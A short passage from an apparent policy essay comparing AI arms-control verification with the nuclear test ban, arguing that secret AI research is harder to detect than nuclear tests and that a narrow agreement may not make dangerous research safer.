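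Detection is less likely to improve with AI the way it did with nuclear tests. Every underground explosion shakes the ground, and seismologists could learn from each one, but secret AI research may give outsiders no such signal. AI also has no close equivalent to fallout, which reached millions of people who had never seen a test and stopped building up once the tests moved underground. A narrow AI agreement that left the most dangerous research legal would not necessarily make that research safer for the public.
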